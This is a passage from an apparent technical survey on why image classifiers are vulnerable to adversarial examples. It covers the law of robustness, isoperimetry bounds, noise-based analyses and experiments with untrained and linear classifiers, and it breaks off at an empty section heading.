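In the simplest case, the labels are pure coin flips, +1 or −1. Let f be a function with Lipschitz constant L, fixed before anyone sees the data. Its mean is at least 1 away from one of the two labels, say +1. By isoperimetry, the chance that f equals +1 at a random image is then roughly exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants. For L = 1 and d = 40, this is about 4 × 10^(−18). About half of the n images have the label +1, and the images are independent, so the chance that f fits all of them is roughly exp(−nd/L²).

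Training, however, selects from many functions. To count them, divide the range of each parameter into k steps, small enough that rounding a parameter to the nearest step hardly changes the function. This leaves k^p functions, or exp(p · log k). The chance that at least one of them fits the labels is no more than the sum of their individual chances:

exp(p · log k) · exp(−nd/L²) = exp(p · log k − nd/L²).

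This probability is negligible unless p · log k is at least nd/L². A network that fits the labels must therefore have L ≥ √(nd/(p · log k)), which is the law apart from constants. Each extra image divides the probability of a smooth fit by exp(d/L²), while each extra parameter multiplies the number of candidates by only k.

Real labels are mostly predictable, so Bubeck and Sellke split each label into the average label for that image and a noise term z_i that averages zero. They show that a training error below σ² − ε requires the average of f(x_i) · z_i to be at least about ε/4. A smooth function is nearly constant, so for any fixed smooth f this average is close to a constant times the average noise, which is close to zero. The same counting argument then applies.

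For a deep network, log k grows with the logarithm of the product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds. That product was about 793,000 for AlexNet, and its logarithm is only about 14. The law also covers distillation, in which a large trained network serves as the teacher for a small one. In that case, the law uses the small network's parameter count and depends only logarithmically on the teacher's size.

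### Why about nd parameters are enough

Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost certainly all at least 1 apart, unless their number is exponential in d. We can therefore put a bump of radius 1/2 on each training image without any overlap:

f(x) = Σ y_i · max(0, 1 − 2‖x − x_i‖).

This function fits any set of labels exactly, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 2. Writing it down takes d coordinates and one label per image, or n(d + 1) numbers in all. The law therefore cannot require many more than nd parameters for a smooth fit.

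A similar construction works with fewer parameters. Bubeck and Sellke first project the images onto d′ = p/n fixed directions, so each centre needs only d′ coordinates. The projection shrinks distances by a factor of about √(d′/d), so the bumps have to be proportionally narrower. This raises the Lipschitz constant to about √(d/d′) = √(nd/p). The law therefore gives the right trade-off, up to logarithmic factors, for all network sizes between about n and nd parameters.

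### The estimate for ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke applied the law to ImageNet in a passage they call highly speculative. They took n = 1.4 × 10^7 images with about 2 × 10^5 pixel values each, and guessed that the effective dimension d is a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixel values. With d = 2,000, a smooth fit needs about 2.8 × 10^10 parameters. The networks that researchers were then training for robustness on ImageNet had between 10^8 and 10^9 parameters. With p = 10^9, √(nd/p) is about 5.3. They suggested that robust ImageNet classifiers may not exist yet simply because networks are a couple of orders of magnitude too small.

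Both inputs are open to doubt. Pope and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of ImageNet at about 40, and the training set most researchers use has 1.28 million images, not 14 million.

| Training images | Effective dimension | Parameters for a smooth fit (nd) | √(nd/p) for 10^9 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 2,000 | 2.8 × 10^10 | 5.3 |
| 14 million | 40 | 5.6 × 10^8 | 0.75 |
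| 1.28 million | 2,000 | 2.6 × 10^9 | 1.6 |
| 1.28 million | 40 | 5.1 × 10^7 | 0.23 |

Any function that equals −1 at one image and +1 at another 1.4 away has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.4, however many parameters it has. For 1.28 million images with an effective dimension of 40, the law therefore gives no stronger bound for a network with 10^9 parameters. Even ResNet50, with about 25 million parameters, has only a factor of two fewer than the law requires for a smooth fit.

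The effective dimension may differ from the estimate of 40, because the law also depends on scale. Bubeck and Sellke note that a d-dimensional sphere of radius r behaves as if its dimension were d/r². If the images in each component of the mixture varied along 40 directions but only within a radius of about 0.14, the effective dimension would be about 2,000 after all. Nobody has measured the effective dimension for photographs.

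The constants matter just as much. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, works them out and gets a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of (ε/512) · √(nd/(cQ)), where Q is the number of parameters p times a logarithm and is at least 3.9p. For Gaussian data with ImageNet's presumed size and dimension, this guarantees only that a network with 10^9 parameters has a Lipschitz constant above about 0.005. The original theorem also limits the number of components in the mixture. With one component for each of a thousand classes, its condition would require more than 100 million images. Constants in such proofs are rarely the best possible, so the true bound may be much higher, but the figure of 5.3 is an unproven guess about the order of magnitude for ImageNet.

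The same rule of thumb works fairly well for MNIST. For 60,000 images and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, it gives roughly one to ten million parameters, compared with 60,000 under the rule of one parameter per image. In the experiments that Bubeck and Sellke compare it with, networks trained for robustness reached about 90% robust accuracy at 200,000 parameters and 95% at three million.

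### Other data and other networks

The factor d comes entirely from the assumption of isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped that assumption and allowed any distribution on a bounded set. Their bound is of order √(n/p), so a number of parameters proportional to n might be enough for a smooth fit.

The factor can vanish in an artificial case. Suppose a source produces only n different pictures, all far apart, and the network has a built-in bump at each one. Each bump needs only one parameter, its height, however many pixel values the pictures have. If we draw n training images from this source, setting each height to the average label for that picture brings the training error well below the noise level. Photographs are not like this, but nobody has shown that they have isoperimetry either. Wu and colleagues say models with 10 to 100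 million parameters can fit ImageNet robustly, which would agree better with their bound than with the estimate of 2.8 × 10^10.

They also prove a bound of order n^(1/d), for n images in d dimensions, that holds for any function, however many parameters it has and however large they are. The bound grows with n because more images in the same bounded space lie closer together, so fitting their noise takes steeper slopes. Wu and colleagues conclude that very large training sets can harm robustness, and suggest that using fewer images may sometimes help. But the effect is tiny at realistic sizes. With 40 dimensions, n^(1/d) is 1.5 for 14 million images, and doubling the number of images raises it by less than 2%. Prach and Lampert's measurements are a better guide to the effect of adding images, and in them each doubling of the sample improved certified accuracy.

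Peter assumed a weaker form of isoperimetry. His theorem covers log-concave distributions, whose densities have a single peak and fall away from it at least exponentially, including some with heavier tails than a Gaussian, for which the original proof does not work. The bound is still of order √(nd/p) as long as Q is at most 61n. For much larger networks, the guarantee weakens to about √d · n/Q, ignoring constants, so a smooth fit might need only about n√d parameters. For 14 million images and 2,000 dimensions, that is roughly 6 × 10^8 parameters instead of 2.8 × 10^10.

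A network with 10^9 parameters and 14 million training images is past the limit of 61n. Peter constructs log-concave data for which the weaker bound is essentially the true one, but the example works only if Q is more than 268 million times n and the dimension is exponential in Q. Nobody knows which bound is right between these two limits.

The assumption about the size of the parameters is easier to remove, at least for shallow networks. Bubeck, Yuanzhi Li and Dheeraj Nagaraj conjectured that a network with one hidden layer of m units needs a Lipschitz constant of order √(n/m) to fit random labels, however large its weights are. Such a network has about md parameters, so this is the same bound as √(nd/p). *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proved the conjecture, up to a logarithmic factor, for units with a piecewise-linear response,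 including the most common kind, which sets negative values to zero.

With unlimited weights, the proof cannot count parameter settings, so it counts the functions themselves. Each unit bends the function along a flat surface. At a point on only one such surface, only that unit bends the function. The slope across the surface is between −L and L on either side, so it changes by at most 2L. Units with enormous weights can therefore produce a smooth function only if they largely cancel one another, and the same function can then be written with moderate weights. The argument does not extend to deeper networks in general, because Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network with very large weights that violates the law.

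Shmalo also trained small networks on 192 random points on a sphere in 24 dimensions, with random labels and a penalty on steep functions.

| Hidden units | Measured Lipschitz constant | √(n/m) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5.52 | 2.83 |
| 96 | 4.88 | 1.41 |
| 384 | 4.75 | 0.71 |

With sixteen times as many units, the bound falls by a factor of four, but the measured Lipschitz constant falls by only 14%. Smoother networks may exist, because the penalty was an imperfect substitute for the Lipschitz constant and training did not reach the minimum. Still, training in this test achieved little of the extra smoothness that the larger size made possible.

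### From a steep slope to errors near images

The law applies only to functions that fit noise. A small network might fit noise-free labels both perfectly and smoothly. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the labels in widely used datasets are wrong. With two classes and errors spread evenly over the images, this gives σ² of about 0.13. For a perfect fit, ε equals σ², so the factor ε/σ is about 0.36 and the ImageNet figure drops from 5.3 to 1.9. Bubeck and Sellke would like to interpret noise more broadly, as the part of the task that good networks still get wrong, but their proof does not cover that reading. They also note that the law would not apply if training stopped before the network fit the noise.

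The law also concerns the steepest slope anywhere, which may be far from any real image. The bump function, for example, is flat at almost every new image, however steep its bumps are. Adversarial examples depend instead on the distance from ordinary images to the decision boundary.

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace the Lipschitz constant with exactly this distance, averaged over the data distribution. They still assume isoperimetry, and they assume that even the best classifier in the family makes some errors on new images. A classifier whose training error is clearly lower than that best error rate then has an average distance to the boundary of at most about √(p/(nd)), provided that p is at least n and d is large. A large average distance therefore again takes about nd parameters. This version of the theorem covers finite families of classifiers,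 which include all networks whose parameters a computer stores with a fixed number of digits. For continuous families, von Berg and colleagues use the average margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, which brings the steepest slope back in.

Their result comes closest to the original puzzle, and we can compare it with a measurement. AlexNet has about 60 million parameters and was trained on about 1.28 million images. With an effective dimension of 2,000, √(p/(nd)) is about 0.15, or a ninth of the typical distance between two photographs. Szegedy and colleagues found errors at about a fiftieth of that distance. Under the bound, AlexNet could therefore be several times more robust than it is, even before we include the unknown constant. With an effective dimension of 40, the bound sets no useful limit at all. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, von Berg and colleagues found that the average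 distance grew with the width of the network.

A smooth fit to the training images also does not guarantee robust accuracy on new ones. The bump function fits the training data with a Lipschitz constant of 2, but it returns 0 at almost every new image, which favours neither class. Having nd parameters is therefore not enough for a useful classifier. Peter says Simone Bombari and co-workers showed in 2023 that one simple kind of network, which keeps randomly chosen features fixed during training, stays fragile at every size, while another kind becomes robust at around nd parameters.

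More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, try to connect the two quantities. If a perturbation has an L2 size of at most ρ, it changes the output by at most Lρ. A function with a mean squared training error of E therefore has an error under attack of at most (√E + Lρ)² on the training images. On new images its error is at least σ², with or without an attack. The difference between the two is at least

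σ² − (√E + Lρ)².

A smooth function that fits noise must therefore do worse under attack on new images than on its training images. More and colleagues derive a lower bound on L from this gap, again of order n^(1/d). When they consider only functions with a small error under attack, the bound also depends on ρ. Neither version of the bound contains the number of parameters, which would enter only with a further assumption such as isoperimetry. The argument still lacks a step from too few parameters to low robust accuracy on new images.

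On CIFAR-10, network size does not seem to be the main obstacle. Prach and Lampert's networks had enough parameters to fit the training images robustly, but they lacked a smooth fit that generalised to new images.

The law also does not explain why different networks make the same errors. It sets a minimum for the steepest slope but does not determine where that slope lies, and networks trained on different images fit different noise.

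## The view that high-dimensional geometry puts errors near every image

If images satisfy isoperimetry, the property on which the law of robustness rests, then any set of images with non-negligible probability lies close to almost every other image. This includes the set that a classifier mislabels, so a classifier with even a small test error would have an error near almost every image, whatever its design or training. On this view, fragility results from a small error rate in a space with very many dimensions.

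### Isoperimetry on a sphere

If points are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, each coordinate of a point typically has a size of about 1/√d, because the squares of its d coordinates add up to 1. If we call one direction north, a point's height above the equator is one of its coordinates. In high dimensions, almost all points therefore lie very close to the equator, whichever direction we call north.

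In three dimensions, the southern hemisphere and a band reaching 0.1 north of the equator together cover 55% of the sphere. In 500 dimensions, they cover about 99%. In 150,528 dimensions, the hemisphere and a band reaching only 0.01 north cover more than 99.9%.

The isoperimetric inequality extends this to sets of any shape. Among all sets that cover a given share of the sphere, a cap around a pole (a hemisphere, if the share is half) grows the least when we add every point within a given distance. A cap that holds 1% of the sphere begins at a height of about 2.33/√d above the equator, which is 0.104 in 500 dimensions and 0.006 in 150,528. Most points lie near the equator, so they are about that far from the cap. Errors of any other shape that cover the same share are closer on average.

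### The concentric-spheres experiment

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this on a problem with an exactly known data distribution. Each point lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which one. After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere.

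The researchers then searched for errors, moving the point back onto its sphere after every step, so every error they found was a possible data point. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, they found errors at an average L2 distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Adversarial examples therefore don't have to lie away from the data. In 100 dimensions the average distance was about 0.7, and they found no errors in the lower dimensions they tried.

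Gilmer and colleagues also proved a bound that holds for any classifier. If it mislabels a share q of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ^(−1)(1 − q) / √d,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For 500 dimensions this gives 0.10 at an error rate of 1%, 0.23 at one in ten million, and only 0.41 at 10^(−20). Making a classifier vastly more accurate therefore pushes its errors only slightly further away. They compared the bound with 60 trained networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters. The measured distances were always close to the bound, so these networks were about as robust as their error rates allowed.

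One of the designs shows how a network can be so accurate and still make errors. It places a point on the outer sphere if

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1,

where the z's are the point's coordinates along axes that the network learns. It is perfect only if every α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 values were outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was about 10^(−20). At a typical point of the inner sphere each squared coordinate is about 1/500, so the sum is roughly the average of the α's, and values that are too high and too low cancel out. The network fails only at points that lie mostly along a few faulty axes, and such points are extremely rare.

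With unlimited training points, the same design learned 500 correct values and had no adversarial examples. The bound therefore allows a robust classifier, but not one that makes a moderate number of errors and keeps them all far from typical points.

Real images are less evenly spread than points on a sphere. MNIST digits vary far more in some directions than in others, and Gilmer and colleagues used this to construct a set that contains 1% of the digits but whose average L2 distance from a digit is 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of MNIST would therefore allow errors to be about five times as far away as the trained network's were.

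### Gaussian noise around a real image

Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs, but researchers can choose the distribution of noise they add to one. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, studied copies of a single image with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on each pixel value. Such noise has isoperimetry whatever the image and the network. If the network mislabels a share q of the noisy copies, with q below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within an L2 distance of

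σ · Φ^(−1)(1 − q)

of an error. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. The noise itself has a length of about σ√d, which is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and 39 for an image with 150,528 values. A typical noisy copy of the larger image is therefore some 170 times closer to an error than to the original.

The formula holds for the original image only if the decision boundary is flat. If a flat boundary lies at distance D, a noisy copy crosses it when the component of the noise directly towards the boundary exceeds D. That component is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, so the error rate is Φ(−D/σ), and an error rate of 1% again gives D = 2.33σ.

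With a curved boundary, the original image can be much farther from any error than its noisy copies are. For example, a classifier might err only on images more than about 39.0 from the original. About 1% of the noisy copies would be beyond that limit, and because noise lengths vary very little, a typical copy would be only 0.16 from it.

Ford and colleagues therefore tested whether real boundaries behave as if they were flat. For each test image from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found the noise level that causes 1% errors and searched for the error nearest to the original image. For most images, the distance to that error was close to what the flat-boundary formula predicts from the noise level. In one ImageNet example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts that the nearest "miniature poodle" is at a distance of 0.246,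 and the search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found one at only 0.024. Adversarially trained networks departed most from the formula, with errors further away than it predicts.

The error rate in noise would have to be extremely low for errors not to lie close to noisy images. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, it would have to fall below about 3 in 10 million for half of the noisy copies to be more than 0.5 from an error. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of standard deviation 0.15. It labelled 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. At the test error rate of 22.5%, half of the noisy copies of a typical image lie within about 0.11 of an error.

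### Why random noise misses what a search finds

Noise spreads its length over all directions, so in 150,528 dimensions only about 1/388 of that length points along any one of them. An attack can put its whole length into the most damaging direction.

On AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues found errors at an average L2 distance of about 2.5 from the original image. If the decision boundary there is flat, random noise with σ = 0.1 per pixel value would cross it with a probability of about 10^(−137), even though the noise is more than fifteen times as long as the attack. For the noise to cause errors even 1% of the time, σ would have to be about 1.07, which is more than the full range from black to white.

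Sutton, Zhou and colleagues measured this difference in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023). They split three collections of small images into pairs of classes and trained a network on each pair. For ImageNet they used two existing networks. They first attacked each image. If the attack found an adversarial example, they then tried 2,000 random perturbations of the image, each no longer than a chosen multiple of the attack's length. The noise columns below give the share of these images that were misclassified after at least one random perturbation. The figures for the small images are medians over pairs of classes, on test images.

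| Images | Values per image | Images with an adversarial example | Noise up to 2 times as long | Noise up to 5 times as long | Noise up to 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53% | 0.1% | 13% | 57% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |
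| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97% | not measured | not measured | 1.4% |

Sutton and colleagues proved that noise up to m times as long as the distance to a flat boundary crosses it with probability at most

½ · (1 − 1/m²)^(d/2).

For CIFAR-10 and m = 10, this is about one in ten million. With 2,000 attempts, noise should change the label of at most 0.02% of images, but it did so for 41%. The attack may have overestimated the distance because it looked for the smallest harmful change along a single direction. If the nearest errors were about 1.6 times closer than the attack found, a flat boundary would produce the observed rate. On ImageNet, the formula gives practically zero, but noise still affected one or two images in a hundred. For those images, the boundary must be much closer than the attack found, or must curve around the image.

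The flat picture therefore explains why noise is a poor way to find errors, but it understates how often noise finds them. The two groups also disagree about noise as a defence. Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy images moderately improved robustness, while Sutton and colleagues found no significant improvement on CIFAR-10 and a large loss of accuracy.

### A bound for every classifier, if the data are spread out

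Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a bound that applies even to classifiers with no test errors. They treat images as points in a cube with sides of length 1, and assume that each class has a bounded density. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere, on a scale where an even spread over the whole cube has density 1. Suppose also that the classifier gives this class's label to no more than half of the cube. Then a random image of the class is either mislabelled or within an L2 distance ε of a different label, with probability at least

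1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

(The printed theorem has 2π in the exponent, but the proof gives π.)

The other labels together cover at least half of the cube, so by isoperimetry the points further than ε from all of them have a total volume of at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε). Only these points are safe. If a class has density at most U, the probability that an image from it is safe is at most U times that volume.

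If a class were spread evenly over the cube, U would be 1, and at least 99.3% of its images would be within a distance of 1 of a point with another label. Two random points in the cube are about 158 apart when d is 150,528. The guaranteed distance stays the same as d grows, even though images get farther apart.

However, the bound weakens quickly as the images become less spread out. If a class fills a box half as wide as the cube in every direction, its density is 2^d, and the bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 182. The typical distance between two ImageNet photographs is about 130, so the theorem is then useless for photographs.

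Shafahi and colleagues recognised this limitation, and used enlarged MNIST digits to show that extra dimensions alone need not make images harder to classify robustly. They replaced each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. Any classifier for the small digits also works on the large ones if it first averages each block. Averaging shrinks the L2 norm of a perturbation by a factor of at least b, so an attack on the large digits must have at least b times the norm of an attack on the small ones. The norm of the digits also grows by a factor of b, so the best achievable robustness relative to the size of the image does not change.

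Ordinary networks nevertheless became much more fragile on the enlarged digits. The perturbations needed to fool adversarially trained networks doubled in length each time the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifier. The ordinary networks' growing fragility therefore came from their training. Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixel values with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 networks were far more fragile, with or without adversarial training, which suggests that the variety within each class matters more than the number of pixel values.

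### Untrained networks

Isoperimetry can also come from a network's random initial weights, in which case the distribution of the images does not matter. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved such a result for convolutional networks before training. The input is a row of positions with k values each, and the first layer applies the same random weights at every position. For any fixed input, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32) over the weights, the output either is zero or changes sign within an L2 distance of

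τ/√(k − 2)

times the length of the input. This version of the theorem requires units whose output changes sign when their input does, and an even k. A similar one covers networks of fixed depth whose units set negative values to zero.

The proof applies the same rotation to the values at every position. The random weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so rotating the input has the same effect as drawing new first-layer weights. Reversing the sign of the input also reverses the sign of the output, so half of all rotations give a positive output and half a negative one. Rotations in high dimensions have isoperimetry, so most of them lie close to one that gives the opposite sign.

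The guarantee is weak for photographs because k is the number of values at one position, not in the whole image. A colour picture has three values per pixel, which is too few for the bound to be useful. If a network takes separate patches of 16 by 16 pixels as input, k is 768, and the bound gives a 95% probability of a sign change within a distance of 39% of the image's length. A change that large would be obvious, although the full theorem gives a shorter distance when the patches differ strongly from one another. Daniely shows that a network can be fragile before training, but training could in principle remove the fragility.

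### Localised classes

The main objection to the geometric view is that real images may not be spread out enough for it to apply. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, worked out how compact the data must be for a robust classifier to exist. They call a class concentrated if nearly all its probability lies in a region whose volume is exponentially small in the dimension d. "Localised" is clearer, because "concentration of measure" is already a name for the spreading effect behind isoperimetry.

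Scale all images to fit in a ball of radius 1, and suppose some classifier has an error rate of at most δ under every L2 perturbation up to size ε. Then at least one class has a share 1 − δ or more of its probability in a region with a volume of at most

C · e^(−dε),

where C is the volume to which the classifier gives that class's label. If all K classes are equally common, this holds for every class, with Kδ in place of δ and the largest such volume as C. To prove it, start with the region that has a given label and cut away every point within ε of its edge. The safe images are in what remains, and a standard inequality about volumes shows that this is at most (1 − ε)^d of the original region.

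With d = 150,528 and ε = 0.01, the safe part is at most 10^(−657) of the region. In the usual pixel units, this ε is an L2 distance of about 1.9, somewhat less than the distance at which AlexNet fails. Making a box 1% narrower in every direction reduces its volume by the same factor, so the condition is mild in terms of length even though the fraction is tiny.

Localisation is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition on separation, which requires each class to have at least 1 − δ of its probability in some region and at most γ of it within 2ε of the other classes' regions. Under these conditions, some classifier has an error rate of at most δ + γ under perturbations of size ε. This classifier gives each class's label to every point within ε of that class's region, except where these expanded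 regions overlap.

Their example of such data is a sphere with one class packed around the north pole and the other spread over the rest. Points in the first class have distances from the pole spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. In high dimensions nearly all of the second class lies close to the equator, far from the first. A flat cut at distance 0.1 from the pole separates the two, and a perturbation of 0.01 can push only a tenth of the first class and almost none of the second across it. The bounded-density theorem does not apply, because the density at the pole is infinite. The result shows that a robust classifier exists, but gives no general way to learn one from a sample.

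### What happens as resolution rises

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested both localisation and fragility on three image datasets, each shrunk to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. The datasets were photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed, 15 classes), photographs of food (Food-30, 30 classes), and artificial images that the network had to match to one of ten image generators (ResynthDB). On each dataset at each resolution, they trained four kinds of network with ordinary training, adversarial training, and each of two filters that clean the image first, for a total of 192 networks.

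To measure localisation, they drew a box around the images of each class, with sides along the directions in which the class varies most and least. They then calculated

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / d,

so that e^(−λ) is a typical side length, where 1 is the full range of a pixel value. They did this at widths from 32 to 96 pixels, because the method needs more images than dimensions.

| Dataset | Average λ at 32 pixels | At 48 | At 64 | At 96 | Typical side at 32 | Typical side at 96 |
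|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

The classes are strongly localised by this measure, and more so at higher resolution, though part of the rise may come from the method. At 96 pixels an image has 27,648 values, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues obtained at least 30,000 images per class by altering a few hundred or a few thousand originals. A sample this close to the minimum makes the box too thin in some directions. A box around all the VegSeed classes together also had a λ of 2.31 at 96 pixels, which means that much of the localisation is common to all the images. λ does not measure how well the classes are separated, which robustness depends on.

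At the measured values of λ, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues does not guarantee errors as close to images as real attacks find them. If a box has volume e^(−λd), the density inside it must reach at least e^(λd) somewhere. The bound can guarantee errors only if the mean squared change per pixel value is large enough to outweigh this density, which means exceeding roughly λ/π. Even for the lowest average λ, 0.80, this is 0.25, or a typical change of half the range from black to white. Real attacks need a mean squared change of between about a millionth and a ten-thousandth, and sometimes less.

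The networks became more fragile at higher resolution, even though the theorem no longer predicts anything. The researchers measured fragility by the mean squared distortion at which an attack succeeds on 90% of the images that a network labels correctly. For the most robust network at each resolution, this distortion fell about 15-fold on VegSeed, six-fold on Food-30 and more than 20-fold on ResynthDB between 64 and 400 pixels.

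Mean squared distortion can fall without the perturbation getting shorter, because a larger image has more values to change. The L2 length is √(d × mean squared distortion), where d is the number of values, and d is 39 times as large for a 400 × 400 image as for a 64 × 64 one. The table gives both measures for three of the networks. CLIP is a network trained on images with captions, used here with a small classifier on top.

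| Network and dataset | Measure | 64 pixels | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ordinary training, VegSeed | Mean squared distortion | 1.74 × 10^(−6) | 9.02 × 10^(−7) | 3.66 × 10^(−7) | 1.73 × 10^(−7) |
| | L2 length | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| ResNet50, adversarial training, Food-30 | Mean squared distortion | 3.16 × 10^(−4) | 1.49 × 10^(−4) | 8.65 × 10^(−5) | 5.68 × 10^(−5) |
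| | L2 length | 1.97 | 2.71 | 4.12 | 5.22 |
| ResNet50, ordinary training, ResynthDB | Mean squared distortion | 6.93 × 10^(−6) | 1.92 × 10^(−6) | 8.21 × 10^(−8) | 5.26 × 10^(−8) |
| | L2 length | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.16 |

For CLIP on VegSeed, the mean squared distortion falls tenfold while the L2 length roughly doubles. The length also rises for every network on Food-30, but on ResynthDB it falls for most versions of ResNet50 and of the smaller MobileNet.

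These numbers can be compared with two predictions. If resolution made no difference, as with the best classifier for enlarged digits, the mean squared distortion would stay the same and the L2 length would grow 6.25-fold, in proportion to the image. If the distance guaranteed by the bounded-density theorem applied with a fixed U, the L2 length would stay the same and the mean squared distortion would fall 39-fold. The results for CLIP on VegSeed fall between these predictions. As resolution rises, attacks become easier because they need a smaller change relative to the image, which also makes them harder to see, but the nearest error is usually no closer in L2 distance.

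This experiment changes more than the number of dimensions. CLIP resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so it receives 150,528 values at all four resolutions, yet its fragility still changes. Larger images also contain finer detail that a network can learn to rely on. The effect was strongest on ResynthDB, where the classes differ only in faint traces left by the image generators.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also studied targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label. They proved that, if the densities are bounded and each label covers at least a fixed share V of the cube, choosing the label adds at most about √(ln(1/V)/π) to the L2 distance. For a thousand labels of equal volume, this is about 1.5 in any dimension. Like the theorem it extends, this one assumes bounded densities, and densities are not bounded in practice. But in the experiments, targeted attacks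 on the most robust networks were only about 1.5 to 2 times as long in L2 as untargeted ones, averaged over target labels.

### How much of the geometric view survives

Localisation invalidates the argument that every classifier of photographs must be fragile. It does not affect the result of Ford and colleagues for noisy images, because Gaussian noise satisfies an isoperimetric inequality however the photographs are distributed. If a network misclassifies a measurable share of the noisy copies of an image, most of the noisy copies are very close to an error. This is the best-supported part of the geometric view, but it does not explain why networks misclassify so many noisy images, or why their decision boundaries near clean photographs are often so nearly flat.

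Geometry also does not explain why networks share errors even when they have no training images in common. Suppose two networks each have a flat boundary 2.5 away from the same image, in unrelated directions. In 150,528 dimensions, a perturbation that reaches the first boundary typically moves the image only 2.5/√150,528, or about 0.006, towards or away from the second. Sutton and colleagues prove that a single perturbation can fool one network on nearly all images of a class, but their result does not cover a second network with a different boundary. Since real networks do share errors, their boundaries must lie in related directions, and something in the data or the training must align them.

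## The view that training leaves most directions of image space unconstrained

Photographs vary along far fewer directions than an image has pixel values, and a training algorithm adjusts a network only in response to how the training images vary. On this view, the network's behaviour in the remaining directions is largely accidental. Test images do not vary in those directions either, so this behaviour does not affect test error, but an attacker can exploit it.

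### A linear classifier with untouched weights

Take a classifier that gives an image x the score

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

and returns the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly moves each weight a small step against the slope of the loss. For a training image with label y and the usual logistic loss, that slope is

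−y · x_j · s,

where s is between 0 and 1 and approaches 0 as the score becomes more clearly correct. If x_j is zero in every training image, the slope for w_j is zero at every step, so w_j keeps its random starting value.

Suppose that images vary along only 40 of 150,528 directions, and choose the axes so that every image is zero along the other 150,488. (An axis can be a pattern across the whole picture rather than a single pixel.) Training doesn't change the weights on those 150,488 axes. Standard starting weights have a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is 150,528, so the unchanged weights form a vector u with a length of about 1. This vector adds nothing to the score of any real image, so the classifier can have a test error of zero whatever u is.

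An attacker who subtracts 5u from an image lowers its score by about 5. This flips the label of an image with a score just below 5, even though at that score s is already under 0.01 and training has nearly stopped. The perturbation has an L2 norm of 5, which is 1/26 of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. It changes a typical pixel value by 0.013, or about three brightness levels. Random noise with the same norm changes the score by only about 0.013, because almost none of it points along u.

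Smaller starting weights reduce the problem. Making them ten times smaller makes u ten times shorter, so the attacker needs a perturbation of size 50. Weight decay also helps. It penalises large weights by multiplying every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty. Gradients from the loss counteract this shrinkage in weights that affect the outputs on the training images, but nothing restores u. With ηλ = 0.00005, u keeps 61% of its length after 10,000 steps and 0.7% after 100,000. By then the attacker would need a perturbation of about 740, far more than the distance to another photograph.

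### Two-layer networks

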